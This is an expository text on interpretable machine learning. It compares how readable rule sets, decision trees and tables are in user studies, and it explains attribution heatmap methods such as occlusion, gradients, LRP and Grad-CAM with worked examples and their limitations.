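Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 seconds faster for meals and 13 seconds faster for medicines when the rules spelled out the conditions instead of using names for them. The researchers had expected names to save time by making the rules shorter. The names may have slowed people down because separate definitions make a rule set harder to scan. A designer who shortens a rule set by inventing abbreviations may therefore make it slower to read. The delay might be smaller for a word that readers already know, such as "guarantor", but the experiments did not test this.

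Speed and accuracy also depended on the kind of question. People had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation they were given, or answer a counterfactual question about whether a recommendation would still be right or wrong after one fact about the alien changed. They were slowest on counterfactual questions in five of the six experiments and least accurate on them in all six. In the two experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 and 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high. This is probably because people have to go through the rules twice, once for the original facts and once for the changed ones.

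An applicant who wants to know whether a guarantor would change the bank's decision is asking a counterfactual question. People were also less accurate in Piltaver's "explain" task, where they had to work out what would change an animal's class. Someone who can follow a model to its output may therefore still be unable to work out how to get a different one.

None of the changes to the rule sets had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made any difficulty show up as longer response times. The practice questions also screened out nearly three in five recruits, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules. A less selected group would probably make more mistakes with the same rule sets.

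### Tables, trees, lists and sets

Other experiments kept the task the same and compared formats. One of the formats is the decision table, which shows every combination of conditions that matters, with its outcome. For the loan policy, it looks like this:

| Income below 30,000 | Guarantor | Missed payments 0 or 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any | Approve |
| Yes | No | Any | Refuse |
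| No | Any | Yes | Approve |
| No | Any | No | Refuse |

Each applicant fits exactly one row of the table. In 2011, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared tables of this kind with trees and rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent, and the results favoured tables.

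Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-oriented assessment of classification model understandability*, asked 50 students which of two models was easier to understand. The models came from three programs that learn trees and three that learn rules, and overall the students found the trees easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues report that the study found more complex models less understandable, but Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Both accounts could be true if larger models were usually, but not always, harder to understand.

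Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared rule sets with rule lists in *Interpretable decision sets* (2016). According to Lage and colleagues, people were faster and more accurate with rule sets than with rule lists at describing the model's local decision boundaries, where its output changes from one label to another.

A tree can also be easier to use than a shorter rule list. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) showed a 31-node tree and a much smaller rule list to 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Both were surrogate models, fitted to imitate a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. One question asked the students which conditions were relevant for a particular group of patients. 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the list, where they had to notice that only the first three lines mattered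 for patients on arthritis medication. Over all five questions, the students did significantly better with the tree.

Bastani and colleagues also compared a tree of 15 nodes with a rule set, both imitating a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The students again did at least as well with the tree, but this time the difference could have been due to chance.

Understanding a surrogate helps only if it agrees with the original model. Bastani and colleagues could check four diabetes questions against the random forest. The tree's answers matched the forest on all four and the list's on three, so someone who read the list perfectly would still have been wrong about the forest on one question.

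### Why different formats win

The formats do best at different tasks, probably because each puts different information in one place. Suppose a reader wants to know whether missed payments matter for low-income applicants. In the loan tree, the low-income branch doesn't test for missed payments, so the answer is no. In the rule list, the reader has to notice that the first two lines together decide every low-income case, so none reaches the line about payments. The question about arthritis medication required the same kind of reasoning.

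The rule set is easier to use than the list for finding out how to get approved, because the reader can read its two rules separately, while the list's line about missed payments depends on the lines before it. A table is convenient for comparing two versions of the policy because the reader can go through it row by row.

Tables lose some of this advantage as the number of features grows. A table that lists every combination of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 rows, although merging rows may shorten it. The experiments also differ in their participants' experience, not only in format. Business students who had never seen a decision tree may reasonably prefer a table, while graduate students in machine learning have had years of practice with trees.

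Lipton's comparison with a compact network has been tested less. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) asked 15 people to work out what a tree, a rule list and a small neural network for the pole-balancing task would each do in five situations. To make the network manageable, the researchers reduced its weights to two possible values and removed the non-linear steps. Participants still rated the tree and the list significantly higher for interpretability and usability, and were faster with both. When they saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it.

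This is evidence that a small tree is easier to follow than a small network, at least for 15 people and one task. None of these experiments tested Lipton's point that a compact network may be easier to follow than a *large* tree.

A more recent experiment shows that following a tree correctly can mean little. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to use a decision tree to infer the next action of a program that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The participants answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree. The experiment used only one tree and no other format, so it cannot show whether a rule set would have been easier. It is also hard to know what the participants were reading, because the printed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree described in the paper starts by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

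The features also have no names, so a person can check whether feature 13 is above 0.81 without knowing what it measures. In Lipton's terms, such a tree may be simulatable but is not decomposable.

### When people prefer longer rules

Even if shorter models are faster to use, people may not find shorter rules more convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, tested this with 390 people, who made nearly 3,000 judgements about learned rules in four subject areas. The study found no evidence of a preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four areas.

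This doesn't contradict the experiments on reading times, because Fürnkranz and colleagues measured plausibility. They call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and plausible if people are likely to accept it as an explanation. They give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but not believable.

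A longer rule may seem more plausible because it tells a fuller story. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their results to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, a bank might explain a refusal by "four missed payments" or by "four missed payments, a low income and no guarantor". The second explanation sounds more thorough, but if four missed payments always lead to a refusal, the other conditions are unnecessary and could mislead the applicant.

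Longer explanations can therefore harm readers who prefer them. Lage and colleagues mention a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or missing ones prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A bank or hospital that chose explanations only by asking people which they liked could end up with ones that are more convincing but no more useful.

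Plausibility also depends on what people already know about the subject. In a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues, cited by Fürnkranz and colleagues, experts found rules more acceptable if they respected monotonicity constraints. For example, a constraint might require that the predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises. The three rules for Broward County break a similar expectation about age, because the prediction for a woman with three prior offences switches back and forth as she gets older. Adding a rule to fix this would make the model longer but perhaps easier for a judge to accept.

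### The price in accuracy

Making a model smaller usually restricts the functions it can compute, which may make its predictions worse. Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that using an interpretable model often means sacrificing accuracy. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off for structured data with meaningful features, arguing that complex classifiers often do no significantly better than much simpler ones once the features are well prepared. This is partly because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of them probably includes a simple one. For example, CORELS matched the accuracy of COMPAS in Broward County, though one data set cannot show whether this holds generally.

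The largest recent comparison of interpretable models partly supports Rudin. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets. The task was to predict one of two labels in 79 of these and a number in the other 137. They limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

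On the two-label tasks, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods, including both kinds of decision tree, overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order among them. An explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each feature and adds up the values from these curves, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. It is usually harder to read than a small tree because the reader has to take all the curves into account.

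The choice of model mattered much more when the task was to predict a number. Explainable boosting machines performed best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Decision trees were in the lowest group and fell further behind when the test data had different values from the training data.

A small tree approximates a sum of numeric features poorly because each leaf predicts a single number. Suppose that a price is the sum of five independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A formula with five weights predicts the price perfectly. A tree with six tests on each path has 64 leaves, enough to split every feature in half and one of them into quarters, but it accounts for only about 79% of the variation in price. Splitting all five features into quarters would raise this to about 94%, but would require 1,024 leaves.

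A yes-or-no prediction can often be right even when the estimate behind it is inaccurate. If the question is only whether the price is above some limit, an error in the estimated price matters only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of that limit. This may be one reason the two-label tasks showed so little difference between models.

Billa and colleagues did not include random forests or ordinary neural networks, so their results cannot show how much accuracy people lose by avoiding them. They cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but that comparison focuses on models that add up curves. Rudin could therefore be right that *some* interpretable model is usually accurate enough, even if a tree with ten leaves is not.

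A learning program that searches more thoroughly can produce a smaller tree with little loss of accuracy. In the same benchmark, the optimal-tree program GOSDT produced significantly smaller trees than the ordinary greedy method, and the greedy trees were only slightly more accurate. The main drawback was that GOSDT took about a hundred times as long to train. The extra time would probably be worthwhile for a bank that trains a model once a month and sends out thousands of refusals.

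A tree at the six-level limit can have 64 leaves, almost six times as many as the largest tree in Piltaver's experiment. Accuracy results for "interpretable" trees may therefore come from trees larger than any that participants read in these experiments.

### Small trees in place of networks

The cost is easier to see where researchers have put trees and networks to work on the same task. Silva and colleagues trained "soft" trees, in which each test weighs all the features together and sends a case partly down both branches. Soft trees are convenient to train but hard to read, so they then converted each test to a single feature with a sharp threshold. These were the average scores in 2020, where higher is better:

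| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Readable tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Tracking wildfires | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Battles in StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The readable tree did almost as well as the network at balancing a pole and better at tracking wildfires, but far worse at landing. The soft tree did at least as well as the network on every task, so the readable tree's losses came from making its tests readable rather than from the branching structure.

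Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. They trained networks to play three games and fitted decision trees to imitate them. The table gives each tree's score as a share of the score of the network it imitated, for two standard training algorithms, PPO and DQN:

| Game | Network trained with PPO | Network trained with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| RoadRunner | 102.7% | 98.9% |
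| LunarLander | 81.8% | 45.6% |

A third algorithm produced networks that repeated a single action in the first two games, so any tree could copy them. In LunarLander, the tree that kept only 45.6% of the score still chose the same action as its network in 78% of situations. One wrong action in a game changes the situations that follow, so a tree that imitates its network fairly well can still perform badly.

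Qian and colleagues printed their trees with only three levels but measured the scores with the full trees, so the high scores in Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner don't show that a small tree can replace a network for playing from images. The trees also rely on a convolutional network, which first turns the picture into 16 numbers for the tree to test. A reader can understand the tests in LunarLander, where the features are physical quantities such as vertical speed and angle. In Ms. Pac-Man, a reader can follow every test to the right action and still not know whether the program was reacting to a ghost or a piece of fruit.

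## How is a convolutional network explained by regions of its input?

The 16 numbers that the Ms. Pac-Man tree tests have no names, and neither do most other values inside a convolutional network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network whose first layer alone turns one photograph into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values, or 290,400 numbers. Researchers can sometimes work out what a map responds to, but it may not be obvious. For one map in the fifth layer, the image patches that produced the strongest responses seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus had to trace the responses back to the pixels to find that the map responded to grass in the background.

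A convolutional network also has too many weights to read, and a reader cannot follow a single short path through them, the way they can in a decision tree. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) presents a network that recognises plant diseases and is small by current standards, but reading its weights at one per second without a break would take 14 days.

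Researchers therefore usually explain a prediction with a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the scoring behind it attribution. For an output *S* and input features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, an attribution method returns one score *R*ᵢ per feature. Red often marks features that raise the output, and blue those that lower it. Attribution methods differ in their definitions of importance.

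### Hiding part of the picture

The most direct method is occlusion, which covers part of the picture and runs the network again. In its simplest form, the score of a feature is

*R*ᵢ = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with *x*ᵢ = 0).

It answers the question "how far does the output fall without this feature?"

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most likely label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore does not show that the response matters for the label.

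For the stripe network from the first section, we can turn each pixel black in turn and see how much the "stripe" score of 14 falls:

```
Picture          Fall in the score
1  7  8  2        0   0   0   0
0  8  9  1        0   8   9  -1
2  7  8  0       -2   7   8   0
1  8  9  1       -1   2   1  -1
```

The negative numbers belong to background pixels. Darkening these pixels sharpens the edges of the stripe, which raises the score. The pixels at the bottom of the stripe have low numbers even though they are as bright as the ones above, because each filter fits almost as well one row higher, and max pooling switches to that position when a bottom pixel goes dark. The top row scores zero because max pooling already selects the lower position. If we black out the top and bottom pixels of the third column together, the score falls by 9, although it falls by only 0 and 1 when we black them out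 separately.

The result therefore depends on how much we hide at a time. Ancona and colleagues show this on a photograph, where only hiding larger patches produced a heatmap focused on the main subject. Occlusion is also slow. Hiding each pixel of a 224 by 224 picture separately takes 50,176 runs of the network.

### Learning what to hide

Instead of trying a fixed square everywhere, a computer can search for the best region to hide. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value *m* between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). Deleting can mean replacing the pixel with a constant colour, adding noise or blurring. Their "deletion game" looks for the mask that minimises

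λ × (total amount deleted) + *S*(masked picture).

The first term keeps the deleted region small, and the second favours masks that sharply lower the class score. The resulting mask shows the smallest region whose removal stops the network from recognising the object. The reverse task, called a "preservation game", is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high.

The preservation game resembles the search for a sufficient reason in a tree, but its guarantee is much weaker. In the stripe picture, two pixels are enough to keep the label: the ones with brightness 8 in the second and fourth rows of the second column. With everything else black, the filters give 0 and 16, so "stripe" scores 0 + 16 − 30 = −14, "single edge" scores 0 − 16 = −16, and the label stays "stripe". But if the right-hand column were white, the label would be "single edge". The two pixels are sufficient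 for one way of filling in the rest, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold for every way.

The search can also find masks that work only because of quirks in the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, which stopped the network from recognising the cup. To prevent this, they make the mask smooth and coarse, and shift it slightly at random during the search so that its effect can't depend on exact pixel positions. With these changes, the mask for a Pekinese dog covered only the face, and the mask for a truck covered only the upper half. Another method had highlighted the truck's rear bumper, but hiding the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

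### Gradients

The gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, without hiding any of it. It contains one number per input feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all these numbers, by the procedure that also helps adjust the weights in training.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heatmaps from the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. Since a colour pixel has three values, they used the largest of its three gradients. Montavon and colleagues give a common variant that squares the gradient:

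*R*ᵢ = (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)².

A network with two inputs is enough to show what this measures:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2 · ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

For *x* = (2, 1), the two ReLU units give 1 and 3, so the output is 2 · 1 + 3 = 5. Both units are active, so near this point the function is 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = 3*x*₁ − *x*₂, and its gradient is (3, −1). If *x*₁ rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises to 5.3, and if *x*₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output falls to 4.9. The squared gradients are 9 and 1.

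These scores add up to 10, which is the squared length of the gradient and not the output. Montavon and colleagues explain that for a network that detects cars, such scores tell us what would make the picture more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. To answer the second question, we can multiply the gradient by the input:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

This gives 2 · 3 = 6 for *x*₁ and 1 · (−1) = −1 for *x*₂. These scores add up to the output, 5, so each score is that input's contribution to it.

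The two questions can lead to opposite rankings. Ancona and colleagues give the example of someone who invests $100,000 in an asset that will be worth 1.05 times as much in ten years, and $1,000 in another that will be worth ten times as much. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second asset. But the first will contribute $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000.

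A linear model has the same gradient for every input. Fong and Vedaldi object that its gradient heatmap would therefore look identical for every picture and could not show what was important in any particular one. They find that the problem is smaller for neural networks but still present, and suggest that it may explain why gradient heatmaps often highlight parts of a picture that contain no obvious evidence.

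The stripe network has a milder form of the problem. All twelve pixels in the lower three rows have a gradient of 1 or −1, so the squared gradients mark the dark background as strongly as the stripe. Gradient times input gives nearly the same map as occlusion, except that the two pixels at the bottom of the stripe score 8 and 9 instead of 2 and 1. The scores differ because the gradient describes only small changes, which are too small to make max pooling switch to the upper position.

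These scores add up to 44, but the output is 14. The difference comes from the constant −30 in the "stripe" score, which isn't assigned to any pixel. Montavon and colleagues point out that gradient-times-input scores add up to the output if the network uses ReLU and has no such constants.

Integrated gradients, another common method, compares the picture with a baseline, often a black picture. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the picture, then multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two. The resulting scores add up to the network's output for the picture minus its output for the baseline. Here the output for "stripe" is 14 for the picture and −30 for a black picture, so the scores add up to 44.

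Squaring gradients or taking their absolute values also discards their sign. In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) recommend one map for pixels that would raise the class score if they were brighter and another for pixels that would raise it if they were darker. In the stripe picture, the first map would show the stripe and the second would show the background on either side.

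### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares among the neurons below them, and so on down to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer:

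*f*(*x*) = … = Σ *R* (one layer) = Σ *R* (the layer below) = … = Σ *R* (pixels).

Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation rule to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out. Each pixel's score measures how much of the output that pixel accounts for. A positive score means evidence for the class, and a negative score means evidence against it.

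The basic formula gives each neuron *j* a share of the relevance of neuron *k* above it in proportion to what *j* contributed:

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ) · *R*ₖ,

where *a*ⱼ is the output of neuron *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from *j* to *k*, and the lower sum covers all the inputs *h* of neuron *k*.

In the two-input network, the unit for *x*₁ − *x*₂ contributes 2 to the output of 5 and the unit for *x*₁ + *x*₂ contributes 3, so their relevances are 2 and 3. The first unit received 2 from *x*₁ and −1 from *x*₂, which adds up to 1. Its relevance of 2 therefore splits into 4 for *x*₁ and −2 for *x*₂. The second unit received 2 from *x*₁ and 1 from *x*₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. In total, *x*₁ gets 4 + 2 = 6 and *x*₂ gets −2 + 1 = −1.

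These are the scores from gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence: the two methods always agree if ReLU is the network's only non-linear function. (In practice, LRP adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which the proof ignores.)

But Bach and colleagues stress that the conservation rule allows other ways of dividing up the output. Montavon and colleagues recommend one called α₁β₀, which passes relevance only along positive weights. The unit for *x*₁ − *x*₂ then passes all of its relevance, 2, to *x*₁, and the final scores are 4 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂. They still add up to 5, but *x*₂ now counts as evidence for the output instead of against it.

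A practical advantage of the α₁β₀ rule is that a tiny change in the picture does not drastically change the heatmap. Montavon and colleagues demonstrate this with a small ReLU network that outputs the larger of two inputs. Gradient times input gives all the relevance to the first input at (2.01, 2) and all of it to the second at (2, 2.01), while the α₁β₀ rule divides the relevance almost equally in both cases.

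Here are the scores from four methods for the same network at (2, 1):

| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 | −1 | How far does the output fall if this input becomes zero? |
| Squared gradient | 9 | 1 | How sensitive is the output to a small change in this input? |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | 6 | −1 | How much does this input add to the output or take away from it? |
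| LRP with the α₁β₀ rule | 4 | 1 | How much of the output reaches this input along positive weights? |

No choice of scores could predict the effect of hiding every possible set of inputs, because what one input contributes depends on the other. Setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting *x*₂ to zero raises it by 1, which adds up to a fall of 3, but setting both to zero lowers the output by 5. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including occlusion, integrated gradients and basic LRP, have this limitation unless the model behaves linearly.

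### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping, or CAM, scores regions instead of pixels. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still record roughly where each pattern occurred. The original version requires a network that averages each of these maps and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. The heatmap is then the same weighted sum of the maps themselves:

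CAM = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏ,

where *A*ᵏ is the *k*th feature map and *w*ₖ its weight for the class. The average of the heatmap is the class score (apart from any constant), so the question is how much each position adds to the score.

Many networks don't have this structure. The stripe network, for example, takes the maximum of each map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore replaced the weights with averaged gradients, which a computer can calculate for any convolutional network without retraining it:

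αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ).

Here *y* is the class score and *Z* is the number of positions in a map. For a network with the architecture the original method requires, Grad-CAM gives the same weights as that method, up to a constant factor.

The stripe network has two feature maps of two by two values:

```
Dark to bright    Bright to dark
22  0             0  19
23  0             0  21
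```

Suppose we want to explain the score for "single edge", which is the largest value in the first map minus the largest in the second, or 23 − 21 = 2. Only these two values affect the score, with gradients of 1 and −1. Averaged over four positions, the weights are 0.25 and −0.25. The heatmap is then:

```
Weighted sum      After ReLU
5.5   -4.75       5.5   0
5.75  -5.25       5.75  0
```

The final ReLU removed the right-hand column, which contained the evidence against "single edge". The finished heatmap shows where the support for this label is, but not that a second edge on the right nearly cancelled that support.

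Selvaraju and colleagues chose the ReLU because they wanted only features with a positive influence on the class. They argue that negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture, and report that without the ReLU the heatmap sometimes covers more than the object being classified. In the stripe picture, however, the negative evidence comes from the other side of the same object.

They also map the regions that count against a class, which the ReLU removes, by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. For "single edge", this map has values of 4.75 and 5.25 on the right and zeros on the left. Removing the right-hand edge would indeed raise that class's score from 2 to 23.

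Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 positions, so each value corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. A program enlarges the heatmap and lays it over the picture. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged heatmap by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method.

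Grad-CAM's heatmap depends clearly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer", while the maps from guided backpropagation look nearly the same for both. Grad-CAM is much faster than occlusion but only partly reproduces its results. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.254, where 1 would mean that they ranked the regions identically.

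Even a coarse heatmap can reveal a problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%.

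### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Grad-CAM is still a standard method ten years after its introduction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says it is widely used because it requires no changes to the network, adds little computation and produces heatmaps that pathologists can inspect by eye. The plant-disease network also comes with Grad-CAM heatmaps for both correct and incorrect predictions. Integrated gradients are widely used too, according to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026).

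Users still have to decide which layer to explain. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) averages the heatmaps from two late groups of layers instead of using only the last one. Two hospitals could therefore both report a "Grad-CAM heatmap" for the same network and scan but show different pictures.

Most recent variants change how the feature maps are weighted and combined. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) traces several of them:

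| Variant | What it adds to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Higher-order derivatives in the weights, to locate objects better |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | An average over noisy copies of the picture, which reduces noise but can blur fine detail |
| XGrad-CAM | Weights derived from formal requirements, such as conservation |
| SSG-CAM | Smoothed gradients and a second-order term |

Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the picture with each feature map and weights the map by the network's score for the masked picture, which makes the method more like occlusion but slower. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) lets the gradient weights vary across the map and accounts for resolution when combining maps. These refinements can make a heatmap sharper or less noisy, but it is still a set of scores, one for each position.

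Vision transformers cause a more basic difficulty because they have no convolutional feature maps. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to transformers, most of which do not fully explain how they adapted the method. A transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, and a program can arrange these lists in a grid and treat them like feature maps. The program can take the lists from at least six places in each block of the network. A common choice is just before the patches exchange information in that block. Lists taken later include more context but match locations in the picture less closely, because they also depend on other patches. Wall and colleagues ask researchers to state which version they used, but do not recommend one as correct.

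LRP needs new rules for transformers as well, and these may not conserve the output. *HiLRP* (2026) compares two ways of passing relevance through the attention step, in which patches exchange information. AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights, kept only 29% of the total, while CP-LRP, which treats those weights as fixed, kept 82%. On one standard transformer, AttnLRP's approach located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large, so its heatmap explained the score less accurately.

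## Why is pointing to regions a weaker form of interpretation?

A heatmap leaves out part of what a rule would include, however the method distributes relevance. For a loan approval, it would show that income and missed payments mattered, but not the thresholds or that both conditions had to hold. A reader could not use it to predict the decision for an applicant who meets only one condition.

### Two models with the same heatmap

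A small example is enough to prove the loss. Suppose that two models detect dogs from two numbers, *x*₁ for an ear and *x*₂ for a snout, where 0 means absent and 1 means clearly visible. One model adds the numbers and the other multiplies them:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + *x*₂

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2 · *x*₁ · *x*₂

Each model labels the picture "dog" if its output is 1 or more:

| Picture | Output of *f* | Label | Output of *g* | Label |
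|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and snout | 2 | Dog | 2 | Dog |
| Ear only | 1 | Dog | 0 | Not a dog |
| Snout only | 1 | Dog | 0 | Not a dog |
| Neither | 0 | Not a dog | 0 | Not a dog |

For the picture with an ear and a snout, the gradient of *f* is (1, 1) and the gradient of *g* is (2*x*₂, 2*x*₁) = (2, 2). Both inputs are 1, so multiplying each gradient by the input leaves it unchanged. The scores for *g* are twice as large, but programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, so both models get the same heatmap, with the ear and the snout equally bright.

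If the dog turns its head so that only the ear is visible, *f* still outputs "dog" but *g* does not. Anyone who predicts the new label from the old heatmap must give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one of them. Knowing the rules would allow a correct prediction for both, because *f* follows "IF ear OR snout THEN dog" and *g* follows "IF ear AND snout THEN dog".

The example does not depend on multiplication, which ReLU networks can only approximate. The function 2 · ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) has the same outputs as *g* for all four pictures and the same gradient at (1, 1).

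With integrated gradients, the two heatmaps are identical even before rescaling. The gradient of *g* rises evenly from (0, 0) to (2, 2) along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its average is (1, 1), which is also the gradient of *f*.

The raw numbers from occlusion do differ between the models. Hiding the ear lowers *f* from 2 to 1, which still means "dog", but lowers *g* from 2 to 0. Occlusion reveals this difference because it runs each model on a second picture that shows only the snout. With ten parts instead of two, there are 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden parts, and hiding one part at a time tests only ten of them.

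### What the network recognised

The example also made interpretation easier by naming the inputs "ear" and "snout". A real heatmap only marks pixels, and the viewer has to name what they show. Even the right name may not be enough to interpret the output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that a viewer can know a network uses the ear without knowing whether it responds to a pointed or a round shape.

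Rudin illustrates the problem with two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, the first showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the second the evidence for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look essentially the same, so the first explains the husky label no better than the second explains the flute label.

Heatmaps for two classes can look the same even when the evidence for one is much stronger. Suppose that the husky score is 3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and the flute score is 0.1*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ represent the ear and the snout. The evidence for a husky is thirty times as strong, but after rescaling, both heatmaps mark the ear and the snout equally. Rudin expects near-identical heatmaps to be common because many methods tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. Printing a heatmap only for the correct label hides this problem, and could make even a network that is always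 wrong look sensible.

Heatmaps for different classes can differ, as the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the cat and the dog showed. But they are hard to tell apart when the evidence for both classes is in the same place, as it usually is for two breeds of dog.

One remedy is to explain why the model scores one class above another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) calls such explanations contrastive and distinguishes them from pointwise ones, which concern a single class ("saliency map" is another common name for a heatmap). Subtracting the flute score from the husky score gives 2.9*x*₁ + 2.9*x*₂, so a contrastive heatmap could show that the ear and the snout both raise the "husky" score relative to the "flute" score. It would still not show which features of the ear have this effect.

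### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

A heatmap may even be wrong about which regions affected the network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network to memorise pictures with shuffled labels. It matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures.

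Both procedures destroy the learned relationship between pictures and labels, so a heatmap that explains this relationship should change. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heatmaps were the same as those of a model trained on the correct diagnoses, they could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The methods differed greatly when the weights became random:

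| Method | Effect on the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs of the scores change almost at once, but the object's outline stays visible |

Guided Grad-CAM adds guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM to give finer detail. Its failure matters because that detail makes it attractive.

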